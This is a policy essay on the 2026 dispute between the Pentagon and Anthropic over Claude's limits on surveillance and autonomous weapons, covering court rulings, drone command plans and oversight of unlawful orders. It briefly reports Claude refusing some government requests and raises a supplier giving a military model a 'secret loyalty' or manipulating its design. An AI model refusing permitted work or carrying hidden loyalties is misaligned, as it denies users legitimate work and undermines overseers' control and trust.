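On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

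One question for the update is what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people can't agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. If a program proposes 300 targets in an eight-hour shift and an officer must approve each one, she has 96 seconds per target. Under the 2023 definition, she has selected the targets, so the weapons that hit them are semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

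The Pentagon has meanwhile changed its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the April revision includes a new chapter on the future, which describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That could be true even if the Pentagon expects to use such systems later. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on them, but doesn't provide any.

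### How the dispute unfolded

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then ordered a new policy requiring all its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

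On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to drop the company's safeguards. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to force the company to drop the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and use of the Act implied that it was essential.

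Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a law that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

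The other law applies to "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national security tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as holding that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

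On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have decided yet. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

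### Unreliable weapons and obedient ones

Amodei gave two reasons for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons, and better technology would resolve only one of them. He argued that today's most advanced models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. If 10,000 drones each had to decide once whether a vehicle was a tank or a school bus, a model that was wrong 2% of the time would make 200 mistakes, while one that was wrong 0.01% of the time would make one. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, and thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence.

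He also argued that such weapons lack oversight, and that without it nobody can rely on them for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". More accurate models would not solve this problem and could make it worse. If a commander orders drones to fire on a peaceful crowd, more accurate drones will do more harm.

Anthropic is better placed to make the first argument, because a supplier usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. It is also normal for a manufacturer to refuse to sell a product for a use the product can't handle. But Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how a democracy should control its army.

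The reliability argument has some historical support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans were in the loop both times. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), writes that the operators didn't understand what the system was doing, partly because of automation. After the second incident, the military effectively stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he thinks it needs rules so that the weapons work as intended. He blames the delays on bureaucracy and slow purchasing, not ethics.

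### Ten million drones

Amodei has also warned that a very small group, or even one leader, could control an army of ten million autonomous drones "if this technology is handled incorrectly", according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), which mostly paraphrases him. Soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful command, and he fears that AI-controlled weapons would remove that check.

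Ten million drones is more than twelve times the roughly 800,000 registered with the FAA. If each human supervisor could handle 1,000 drones, the army would still need 10,000 supervisors, so his warning applies mainly to an army that can operate without human supervisors.

The Pentagon is now bringing its drone work under one headquarters. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer and given powers like the army's or navy's to build up its own forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to start operating by 1 October.

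The new command might centralise the purchase of drones more than their use, unless it also controlled their software updates, because Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

### The case for letting the government decide

Critics of Anthropic can argue that people accountable to voters should make military decisions. Voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws that soldiers must follow, but nobody elected Amodei and voters can't remove him. If he may decide which lawful missions the army can carry out, the head of any company that sells it engines or fuel could claim the same right. One executive might object to autonomous weapons and another to defending a particular ally. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

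Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material. A crew with 200 drones approaching its ship may not have time to try another program, as an analyst at a desk can.

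A company that can restrict a military AI system might also abuse that power, perhaps by giving the system a secret loyalty, so a government has good reason to prevent suppliers from being able to disable its weapons. The June memorandum directed agencies to do this through contracts or other means. It also directed them to buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

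Anthropic's supporters can reply that it never had a veto. Its limits were contract terms, which bind only the parties that sign, and the Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons with another company's model or its own. Amodei acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose other contractors and offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. Because Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, commanders could also plan around them, which they couldn't do with sabotage.

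This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic controlled national defence, but it also means that the refusal gave the public little protection. At the end of February OpenAI announced an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract ruled out using them for domestic mass surveillance, or for directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The second limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that have passed review. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly also accepted the "all lawful uses" standard.

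If every leading supplier had refused together, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to go ahead. But a handful of chief executives would then have had an effective veto, and the objection to their unelected power would have applied in full. A refusal by one company among several is easier to defend, mainly because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

The government's arguments justify ending a contract better than they justify the designation. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a contractor's targeting system depending on Claude, because that dependence might cause the system to fail. It has a much weaker reason to stop the same contractor from using Claude to draft a progress report.

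The June memorandum may discourage other suppliers from asking for limits. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly violated its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as a threat to AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

The "all lawful uses" standard is also less reassuring because the law has gaps. No US statute seems to ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Amodei points out that agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Legislation would probably be a better limit than a supplier's terms or a department's policy, since elected lawmakers would write it and it could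 bind every supplier and commander.

### Congress and the United Nations

Congress hasn't passed such a law. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, the Arms Control Association reports, but both chambers would have to pass them and the president would normally have to sign them. Senators have also proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

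Congress must authorise any new combatant command, so it could attach conditions to the Autonomous Warfare Command, such as a limit on how many armed drones one officer may direct. However, the memo that Vincent obtained states that Hegseth can delegate existing powers "as necessary" if Congress doesn't act, so the Pentagon may be able to set up much of the command without accepting any conditions.

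Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. Their expert group was supposed to finish the elements of a possible agreement before a conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country that wants such weapons can hold up an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but none is in force. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

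### Who could stop an unlawful order

Suppose that in a few years a president orders 2,000 armed autonomous drones to keep Congress from meeting to certify an election he has lost. The drones have passed every review, and the company that supplies their software disapproves of the order.

The company probably couldn't stop them. If agencies have followed the June memorandum, it can't disable the software, and it may not learn of the order until the news covers the drones.

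The officials who reviewed the drones could object that they had approved the drones for use against foreign armies. Directive 3000.09 tells commanders to use weapons only in ways consistent with that approval. But the drones can take off without the reviewers' signatures, and the president nominated all the reviewers and can replace them.

A judge could declare the order illegal within hours, but the ruling would have no effect unless someone in the military obeyed it. Congress could cut off money or impeach the president, but either would take weeks or months and would be especially hard if its members couldn't get into the building. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so this order would fall outside it, but the memorandum also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

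The people who receive the order are the remaining check. US military law requires them to obey lawful orders, but they can refuse one that is clearly illegal. The four-star commander might refuse, but the president could then dismiss him and look for a more willing officer. The operators might also refuse. The president needs 200 of them to cooperate if each can direct ten of the 2,000 drones, but only one if a single operator can direct them all.

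Neither the directive nor the June memorandum sets a minimum number of operators. The Pentagon could add one at the directive's next annual review, but a later secretary could remove it just as easily. Congress could instead write a minimum into the law that creates the new command. A president who wanted to concentrate control of the drones would then have to change the law or openly break it.
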